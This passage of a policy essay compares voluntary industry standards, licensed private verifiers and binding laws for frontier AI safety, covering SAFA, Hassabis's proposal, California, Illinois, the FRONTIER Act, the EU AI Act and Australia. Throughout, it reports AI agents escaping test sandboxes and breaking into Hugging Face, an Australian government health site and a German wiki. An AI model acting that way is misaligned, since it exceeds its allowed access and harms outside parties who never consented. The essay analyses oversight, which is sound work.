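4. It regularly replaces tests that have become outdated or too easy to tell models apart.
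5. Developers help to design the early tests, but the body later writes its own and keeps them secret. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on the test without making it any safer.
6. Once the tests prove reliable, developers have to pass them before they can release a frontier model in the United States.

Outside auditors would help conduct the assessments and develop new tests. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the risks become serious enough.

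This would answer much of the complaint that standards go out of date, but it would be hard to combine with the open procedures that Mueller and Yoo rely on for legitimacy. ISO's enquiry ballot alone takes twelve weeks, almost a full quarter. Hassabis would rely more on the people in charge. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he describes a board with a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

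Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the FINRA model was "excellent", provided that the body was transparent and independent. His support is some evidence that the idea appeals to people outside the industry. But the proposal he endorsed included federal oversight, and SAFA's founders have since gone ahead without it.

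### Why developers did not wait for Congress

Hassabis sees the matter as urgent mainly because companies and countries are in an intense race, and the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. He hoped to have the new body running before the end of 2026.

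Developers also wanted more predictable treatment from the government. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to initially limit GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid a similar freeze. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It fits Mueller and Yoo's claim that the prospect of government action can push companies towards common rules, although here the government had already acted.

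The third reason is political. 李 reports that Congress was moving slowly before the November midterm elections and that the White House had told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

These are reasons to write a standard now, but not necessarily to prefer one to a law. Hassabis wants his tests to become compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can for aircraft. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to accept embedded evaluators. Mueller and Yoo, by contrast, want the government mainly to support private standards and to step in if those fail. A company risks little by backing a law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass, so these statements alone don't prove what developers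 would accept.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A voluntary standard can become costly to ignore even if Congress does nothing, most simply through purchase contracts. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to keep a valid certificate, with a right to cancel if the certifier withdraws it. If enough large customers did this, a developer would need the certificate to stay in business. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves, so the bank may care a lot about leaks of its data and much less about whether the developer's agents break into someone else's network during a test.

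Insurers that cover that kind of damage have a more direct interest in preventing it. An insurer could charge uncertified developers more or refuse to cover them. But it would need some evidence that certified developers cause fewer losses, and there are few past cases to learn from. Insurers also limit how much they will pay, so they have little financial reason to prevent losses above that limit.

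Courts can use a standard in negligence cases, in which an injured party argues that someone failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a standard requires developers to disconnect test machines from the internet. One developer leaves them connected, and its AI agents damage a hospital's records. The hospital could cite the standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if that developer had never adopted it.

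Mueller and Yoo note that a company can also cite its compliance with a standard in its legal defence, although this doesn't guarantee that it will win. Companies that write a standard may therefore rely on it later in court, which gives them a reason to make it easy to meet.

A developer that falsely advertised compliance could also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and has already brought cases over false claims about AI products. A developer that made no claim about compliance would avoid this risk.

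Finally, lawmakers can adopt a standard after companies have tried it out. The last step of Hassabis's plan would do this by making the tests a condition of access to the American market. The rule could apply to foreign developers too, which would give the standard more reach than voluntary adoption. But the government would then be enforcing the standard, so anyone who objects to compulsory rules would probably object to this step too.

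### What the case depends on

The argument depends, among other factual claims, on the claim that accidents lead companies to write rules that would have prevented those accidents. An accident can damage a company's reputation and increase the threat of regulation and the risk of lawsuits, and Mueller and Yoo expect these pressures to improve voluntary standards. But a company can also respond with a reassuring document that changes very little.

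The case also assumes that companies comply with what they sign. Mueller and Yoo mainly give reasons why companies would want to comply, and those reasons are weakest where a safeguard is expensive and a breach is hard to detect.

Outside auditors could detect more breaches if they stay independent of the companies that pay them. Mueller and Yoo say little about auditing, so this part of the model needs a separate argument. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants companies to be obliged to fix the faults that testers find, and testers to have a way to report failed checks to relevant outsiders.

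The case also assumes that someone knows enough to write a good standard. Mueller and Yoo leave open whether tests before and after release need different benchmarks, and Hassabis writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen next. Industry experts may well learn faster than a regulator would, but letting companies write the test won't help if nobody can yet reliably measure whether an agent will stay in its sandbox.

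## The case for private auditors licensed by government

Licensing private auditors is a middle course between standards that companies write for themselves and laws whose technical details soon go out of date. The government would decide what result developers must achieve, then license competing private auditors to work out how to test for it. These auditors are called licensed verifiers or, in many American proposals, independent verification organisations (IVOs).

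### Public goals and private methods

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic call this arrangement a regulatory market. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated. Suppose a government wanted to limit how often AI agents break into other people's systems. The market would work roughly like this:

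1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of break-ins.
2. Private firms apply for licences to regulate developers.
3. The government requires each developer to buy the services of a licensed firm.
4. The firms compete on method. One might run thousands of sandbox trials, while another monitors the developer's network.
5. The government takes away a firm's licence if its clients keep missing the outcome.

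Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think it would attract money and talent to regulation. They say this differs from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, determines the overall outcome. A developer in a regulatory market couldn't pass an audit by lowering its own standards, as it could under the Accord.

According to *Regulatory Markets*, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, has since argued for a market in AI testing companies. Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances, but they want governments to add them to their options quickly.

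### Fathom's opt-in version

Fathom, an American non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar scheme. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who opposes it, compares the two in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. In Fathom's version, developers choose whether to take part. Those that do must get certified by a licensed verifier, and in return they get partial protection from certain kinds of liability. Hadfield and Clark would make developers buy the service, so their scheme doesn't need this reward.

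The two proposals also differ on penalties. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. Scholl objects that Fathom's verifiers could penalize a client only by dropping it, and would then lose the client's fees.

Freedman argues that the arrangement would separate technical questions from political ones. Verifiers could, in a phrase Scholl quotes, "insulate the facts" from governments' "coercive choices". For example, a verifier might report that an agent escaped its sandbox 12 times in a thousand attempts and leave elected officials to decide whether that is acceptable.

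Liability protection gives developers a reason to join, but it may leave an injured person without compensation if a verifier makes a mistake. It also gives developers less reason to fix a danger that the verifier has missed.

### What California enacted

California's lawmakers gradually removed this protection from SB 813, a bill that Fathom sponsored, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early draft made certification an affirmative defence, so a developer sued for injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by proving that a verifier had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

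The final law has neither. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The governor signed the law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating verifiers, but it does not require developers to hire one. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

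The law also lacks the public goal that Hadfield and Clark start from. As late as July, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for minimum compliance and for more advanced safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about all the fields that use AI. The final law has no commission, and it doesn't tell the agency to decide how safe a model must be, only who is qualified to judge safety.

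A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main rules for registered auditors:

- They may not audit their own work, such as a control that they designed for the client.
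- They may not assign anyone who had a responsible job in the audited area at the client within the past 12 months.
- Their staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule.
- They must describe any gaps in the evidence or access they had.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. Auditors must submit information about themselves and staff their audits competently, but registration is weaker than accreditation because the law doesn't require the agency to test their competence before registering them.

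California has therefore regulated AI auditors without making frontier developers hire them. An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law required annual audits, but the final version did not. Business groups had argued that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures. The committee concluded from this that the state first needed rules on who may audit and how. That order is reasonable, but new auditing firms may struggle to survive until developers have to hire them.

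### Illinois, New York and Virginia

Illinois did the opposite with SB 315, which requires companies that develop large foundation models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditors have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the law doesn't set up a system to license them.

The auditors check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. They can see all the material they reasonably need. The developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports. An unfavorable audit could therefore harm a developer's reputation and draw a prosecutor's attention. According to the committee, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

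One of the law's main requirements is that developers write and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer with a weak plan could still do well in its audit, as under the Accord.

New York's RAISE Act requires even less outside scrutiny. Developers must disclose information about their models, but they don't have to pay an outsider to check it. In *A view from DC*, the privacy association IAPP groups the act with California's frontier AI law as a transparency law and says independent audits set the Illinois bill apart. Mondaq reported in April that the New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

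Virginia may go further later. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study a licensing system for verifiers and recommend legislation. If the study goes well, lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which combines the Illinois duty with a federal licence. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and its auditing rules depend on the company's size.

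A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't need a federal licence.

A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Such a developer must also hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. A company whose framework tolerates frequent sandbox escapes might pass the annual audit but fail this assessment. The assessment also covers a developer's internal use of its models, so it would probably include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

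The bill sets one outcome for all verifiers to assess. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. An incident counts as a catastrophe if it alone kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, and the model contributed in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

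Weighing a frontier model's benefits against its risks is much harder than measuring how much a bicycle helmet slows a falling head. Suppose a model will probably save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine. One verifier estimates a one in a thousand chance each year that someone will use it to kill 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, so the model passes. Another verifier estimates a one in fifty chance, or 2,000 expected deaths a year, so the model fails. Neither has much data. People may also reasonably disagree about whether saving 1,000 lives can make up for a small chance of 100,000 deaths. That question is as much political as technical, so Freedman's separation of facts from choices works poorly here.

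The verifier sends its report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

A developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or misleads the department about the assessment can be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for a bad assessment in itself, although the department's regulations could set out when a developer has to fix a problem. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. Breaking that order carries a penalty of up to $10 million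 a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it does not write detailed technical standards into law, so verifiers could change their tests as models improve. The sponsors also argue that the bill would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

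The bill would stop states from enforcing their own new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which include outside audits. That would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement. California's rules might partly survive, because they mostly bind auditors.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported that it was still a proposal on 26 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

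| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Auditors and verifiers; no developer has to hire one | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers | Large and very large frontier developers |
| **Who approves auditors** | The Government Operations Agency designates verifiers and registers auditors | No licensing system | No audit required | The Department of Commerce licenses verifiers, but not the annual auditors |
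| **What they check** | Controls needed to comply with state law; verifiers also need expertise in assessing risk | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | No audit required | Compliance with the developer's framework; for very large developers, also whether it is adequate |
| **What becomes public** | Information about registered auditors, but not necessarily their reports | A summary of the findings | The developer's own disclosures | A summary and a redacted report |
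| **What a failure costs** | An auditor can lose its registration or designation; no automatic penalty for the developer | Bad publicity and possible attention from the attorney general | No audit to fail | No set fine for a bad assessment; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |

### A certified developer causes harm

Suppose a very large developer in California hires a licensed verifier and passes its assessment in March. In June, the developer's AI agents escape during a test and shut down a power company's control systems. Sixty people die in the blackout, and their families sue.

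Under the early draft of SB 813, the developer could have won by showing its certificate. Under the later draft, the families would have had to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by showing that it ignored warnings from its own engineers. The enacted law leaves them with an ordinary lawsuit, in which the developer can cite the audit in its defence and the families can point out what it missed.

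The verifier might still keep its designation in California. When deciding whether to suspend a verifier, the agency must consider matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements and failures to follow standards, but the list doesn't include a disaster at a client. A verifier that honestly followed a poor method could argue that it had done nothing wrong, although the agency may also consider conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence.

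Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the department would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the required outcome. The verifier would be exempt if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. It could therefore keep its licence if it had warned in March that the test machines could reach the internet, but would probably lose it if it had missed the connection.

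The families could still sue the developer, because the bill gives developers no protection from liability. They could rarely sue the verifier, which would be immune from claims over the catastrophe unless the families had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade firms to enter a market in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but it also means a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

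Neither law gives the developer a licence that could be revoked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend its model, but only if the danger was still present or impending.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Scholl thinks verifiers would compete to offer developers the quick, cheap approval they want rather than thorough checks. A verifier that looked for more than the government's minimum would lose business to one that didn't. He compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash, whose clients could take a risky loan package to a more lenient rival.

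Customers may not correct this, since they mostly pay to protect themselves. Scholl contrasts them with people buying a building, who want a strict fire code for their own sake. AI buyers might even see light checks as a sign that the developer was focusing on useful features.

The government could assign verifiers to developers at random, so that no verifier could win clients by going easy on them. But Scholl argues that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

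The nearest published answer to Scholl from Freedman's side is Fathom's statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, although Fathom was not replying to Scholl. Fathom wants the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The statement, as carried by Webull, also describes a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". A verifier that risks its whole business by approving a dangerous model has a reason to be strict. The bill is also closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme than Fathom's own opt-in version was, because it would require the largest developers to take part and give them no liability protection.

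However, the threat of losing a licence is weak if it depends on a disaster. Suppose a lenient verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The verifier then has about a 90% chance of collecting fees for ten years without one. Its managers may reasonably expect to retire before a catastrophe happens. Scholl similarly argues that the penalties rating agencies faced were years away and too small to threaten their survival.

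The FRONTIER Act addresses this better than Fathom's statement does. The department can revoke a licence when an approved model's safeguards are inadequate, even if nobody has been hurt yet. It can also order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. If the regulations let the department choose who does the extra assessment, developers could keep picking their main verifier, but that verifier would know that an assessor the developer didn't choose might repeat its work.

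This would need officials who can tell a lenient assessment from a sound one when two verifiers disagree. Licensing private verifiers is supposed to reduce the government's need for that expertise, but can't remove it. A department that can't judge the tests would have to wait for an accident to find out which verifiers were reliable.

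## The case for binding public rules

Supporters of binding public rules want the law to set safety duties for frontier developers. They also want a public authority that can inspect developers, give them orders and punish those that refuse. Private experts could still write and run the tests, but a developer could not opt out, as it can now by declining to sign the Accord.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued for binding rules in August 2026. *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) called for planning to start at once. Around the same time, he told reporters he was dumbfounded by the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry were developing. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "No, thanks!" He wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to design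 new molecules and start a pandemic.

A month later he called on Congress to pass legislation. Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) quotes him adding that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". That is an exaggeration, since Meta still wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

### People who bear the risk without a vote

In two cases, OpenAI took a risk that harmed an outsider who had not agreed to it. Hugging Face did not help design OpenAI's test and was not asked whether it wanted to take part. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website without the government's consent.

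Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million and prevent an expected $100 million of damage, of which $5 million would fall on the developer and the rest on strangers. The safeguard is worth having, but the developer saves $15 million by going without it. A committee of developers would have the same incentive when deciding whether to put the safeguard in a standard. Lawsuits could make the developer bear more of the loss, but only if the victims can trace the damage to its AI agents and the developer has enough money to pay.

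A legislature represents people outside the industry too, though imperfectly. An open standards body can invite them to its meetings, but the companies that will pay for a safeguard can still keep a veto or ignore the result.

Whoever writes a standard also chooses which harms it covers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) co-wrote a September 2026 paper that, according to Broadband Breakfast, notes that industry proposals mostly deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, a model that unfairly rejects older job applicants could pass every test for hacking and bioweapons. A law can have the same gap, and the FRONTIER Act's assessments also concentrate on catastrophe, but voters can at least press their representatives to broaden what a law covers.

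Governments can also keep the public uninformed. The American administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank calls the framework voluntary in name only. CDT and other groups objected in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned that a lack of accountability would be inconsistent with democratic values and would probably reduce public trust. Such secrecy strengthens the case for a statute in particular, because a developer facing informal pressure may not know what officials want or how to appeal, and the public can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

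### After the auditor finds a fault

If an auditor finds on Monday that a model due for release on Friday can escape from its sandbox, the auditor can report the fault, refuse a certificate or resign, but it can't stop the release. Under the Accord, the matter would go to the board committee, whose members have a duty to the company and its shareholders. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about the federal government's voluntary risk assessment framework, where only reputation and public scrutiny push a company to keep its promises.

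*Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order an evaluation and require the provider to restrict the model's availability. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. A very rich developer might accept that fine to launch before a rival. An order to restrict the model would be harder to accept, because the developer would lose European sales until it fixed the fault.

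Developers could give an auditor some of this power by contract, such as a right to delay a release by 30 days. But a developer could decline to renew the contract after the first delay, whereas the Commission's powers don't depend on the developer's consent.

### Whether voluntary schemes hold back laws

Critics also suspect that companies create voluntary schemes partly to avoid legislation. After an accident, public attention lasts perhaps a few months. If companies announce a scheme during that time, lawmakers can say that someone is dealing with the problem and move on. The public may have lost interest by the time anyone knows whether the scheme works.

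American events in 2026 only partly fit this. The White House's draft order on a public-private regulator had already stalled when the three companies went ahead with SAFA on their own. The voluntary scheme was more a result of the failure to regulate than a cause of it, although it could still make it easier for Congress to wait.

*Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) gives an earlier example, the AI Elections Accord, in which several companies voluntarily promised to counter deceptive election content. The paper describes such efforts as attempts to avoid government measures that companies might like less. Such motives are hard to prove, and voluntary practices sometimes become law later.

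A voluntary scheme could also weaken a law without preventing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. If lawmakers mostly copy what companies already do, the law will require no more than that. However, modest bills usually pass more easily than strict ones, so the pattern might have been the same without voluntary schemes.

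Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, thinks companies cannot put off regulation for long. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI will get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody. He doesn't think these standards must include testing before release. If Clegg is right, a voluntary scheme can only delay regulation.

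### Australia's plan

Australia has moved further than the United States. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company wanting to operate there and propose a new regulator to enforce them. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The same day, the government released the recommendations of its review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

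The law firm Piper Alderman sets out six proposed duties in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- tell the government about incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
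- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first duty covers development as well as deployment, as the Accord's first layer does. The government promises "significant penalties" but has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. It also hasn't settled who would carry out the independent evaluations or how much the evaluators could see. Australia could therefore end up relying on accredited private auditors, as a voluntary scheme would, but developers would have no right to refuse them.

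The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had separately suggested expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how the authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures about an incident against it. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent spent an hour inside a hospital's network and did no damage. If reporting this leads directly to a fine, the company's lawyers may look for reasons not to count it as an incident. Protection would make the company more willing to report, but if it were too broad, a careless developer could escape punishment by reporting first. The November announcement of the new duties did not mention such protections.

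Australia is also a fairly small market, and a developer that disliked the rules could threaten to leave. That threat would weaken if many countries adopted similar rules. In September, as Stan notes, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but their statement was not a treaty.

### How European law uses private standards

The EU has a binding law on AI, yet private standards bodies have a large part in it. The arrangement dates from the 1980s, and European law uses it for toys, lifts and machinery. For AI it works like this:

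1. The law sets an essential requirement, which is a broad legal duty. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must for instance have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to work out the details. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies.
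3. Experts write a draft, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard.
5. A company that follows the harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

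A company may use a method other than the standard, but it must then prove itself that the method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is safer and cheaper. So although elected lawmakers require accuracy to be "appropriate", an unelected private committee largely decides what that means.

European judges have narrowed this gap a little. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. People can hardly object to rules they have to buy before reading, and in 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing some toy safety standards that the Commission had refused to release.

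The AI Act also lets providers carry out their own "conformity assessment" for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) instead describes the assessment as external for uses such as underwriting loans and deciding who gets social benefits. A bank's software supplier with a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have faced an outside audit that European law would not have required.

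### Late standards, and a code in their place

The Commission wanted the AI standards by the end of April 2025. The quality-control standard that CEPA describes came out about fifteen months late, and the Commission still had to recognise it. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, finds slow progress on key standards and guidelines, and delays in setting up enforcement authorities in many member states.

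In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems because companies did not have the standards they needed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Anyone who wants a binding law to rely on private standards has to plan for such delays. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the Commission would then need to find the expertise it had hoped to get from those bodies.

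For general-purpose models, the EU filled the gap with a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It was two months late, but the drafting took less than ten months, which is quick compared with ISO's usual pace.

Signing the code is voluntary, but since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, assess their risks and report serious incidents. A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets these duties until a harmonised standard exists. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, and they must give external evaluators free access to test their models. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show the Commission some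 other adequate way of complying, whereas it could refuse to join SAFA without having to show compliance to anyone.

The code shares one weakness with the Accord, because each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. However, the code requires developers to justify their criteria to the Commission, which can investigate if it finds them too lax.

### Staff, speed and the European record

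Hassabis doubts that an ordinary government agency could do this work. "It would not be able to move fast enough, or have the right resources," he says in The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely*. He also says the new organisation should not be "just an industry body".

His point about resources is a fair description of CAISI. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million and calls this too small to assess models systematically. At the $800,000 salaries that Mueller and Yoo cite for new specialists, the whole budget would pay for 18 people and leave almost nothing for computers. But Sexton cites the figure to argue for mandatory vetting, and governments can change budgets. Hassabis expects the industry to fund the body he proposes, and a law could send the same money to a public agency. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's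 reviews of their products since 1992.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Any new regulator would lack that experience even if it were well funded, and so would SAFA.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to giving security agencies first access to frontier models because it expects government checkpoints to expand, slow innovation and invite political capture. The CDT paper warns that industry can capture a regulator too, and it also warns about "regulatory moats", rules so costly to follow that they protect large companies from smaller rivals. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers, though neither helps much if a regulator depends on the companies for all its technical advice.

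The European record mostly supports Hassabis on speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026, more than five years later. Clegg calls the Act a "dog's dinner" because of the overhaul that followed ChatGPT. He still wants common rules for everybody, so his complaint is about how Europe wrote its law.

There is little evidence yet on whether the law makes models safer. Its duties already applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but did not prevent the attack. The attack is a weak test of the law, because the Commission gained its power to impose fines three weeks later and because the Act's coverage is less clear for models that developers are still testing.

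By 25 September, seven weeks after the new powers took effect, Constantin had found no reported enforcement action against a model provider, but seven weeks is a short time for an investigation. OpenAI had filed an incident report about its own agents occupying a German wiki, which suggests that developers take the duty to report at least somewhat seriously. But developers can only report what they have noticed, so a regulator that waits for them to come forward will sometimes hear from the victim first, as the public did with Hugging Face.

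## Whether accidents lead to strong standards

The case for industry standards depends on companies responding to an accident by writing rules that would have prevented it. Gold mining, private security and offshore oil each had a disaster that led to a standard with outside audits. A strong standard addresses what went wrong and has serious consequences for companies that ignore it. The three standards differ a lot in both respects.

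### The cyanide spill at Baia Mare

Gold mines use cyanide to dissolve gold out of crushed ore, and they store the poisonous waste behind dams. On 30 January 2000 one dam burst near Baia Mare in Romania, and more than 100,000 cubic metres of cyanide solution ran into rivers that feed the Danube. The spill killed a vast number of fish but no people. Accidents in the United States, Guyana and Kyrgyzstan had already made the public wary in the 1990s, according to the International Cyanide Management Institute's *Twenty Years After Baia Mare*, and some people now wanted to ban cyanide from gold mining. A ban would have hurt careful companies as much as careless ones, because nothing else extracts gold from most ore as efficiently.

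Later that year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a mining association convened a meeting of industry representatives in Paris, which set up a steering committee to write a code. A UNEP official said in The Northern Miner's *International workshop considers cyanide code* that a mining industry group had never met to develop a worldwide code on an environmental issue before. The committee met five times in 13 months. It published each draft on UNEP's website and asked 140 groups and individuals for comments, according to doc.surf's *International Cyanide Management Code*. The industry paid for much of this work, and The Northern Miner's *Cyanide code for gold mining* reports that a trade body in Washington raised $800,000.

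The committee finished the International Cyanide Management Code in early 2002, but setting up the institute that runs it took another three years. The first companies signed in late 2005. On 17 April 2006, more than six years after the spill, a mine in Australia became the first to be certified.

Independent auditors visit each participating mine every three years. They check how it stores cyanide, protects its workers and the local water, and prepares for emergencies. The institute publishes the audit reports and the auditors' credentials online. It also sets the criteria for auditors, so a single body maintains the standard and decides who may audit against it, as the planners of SAFA intend to do for AI. Companies that make or transport cyanide can also join, so the audits can cover the chemical from the factory to the mine.

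About twenty years after the spill, 48 mining companies with 134 operations had signed the Cyanide Code. The institute estimated that they produced more than half of the gold from industrial mines that use cyanide. It also wrote that no major environmental incident involving cyanide had happened since the code began, and that the smaller accidents had occurred at operations "not aligned with the Cyanide Code".

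The institute is judging its own scheme here, and its claim depends on what counts as major. Chemistry World reports several cyanide spills since Baia Mare, including a far smaller one of about 200 litres that killed fish in Mexico in 2018. But in September 2015, about a million litres of cyanide solution escaped from the Veladero mine in Argentina, whose owner, Barrick, had signed the code. Companies that volunteer for audits may also have already been more careful than others, so a good record among members doesn't show how much the code achieved.

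### The shootings in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American security company working for the US State Department, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. Contractors like them were immune from Iraqi law at the time, and it was unclear how far American criminal law applied to them.
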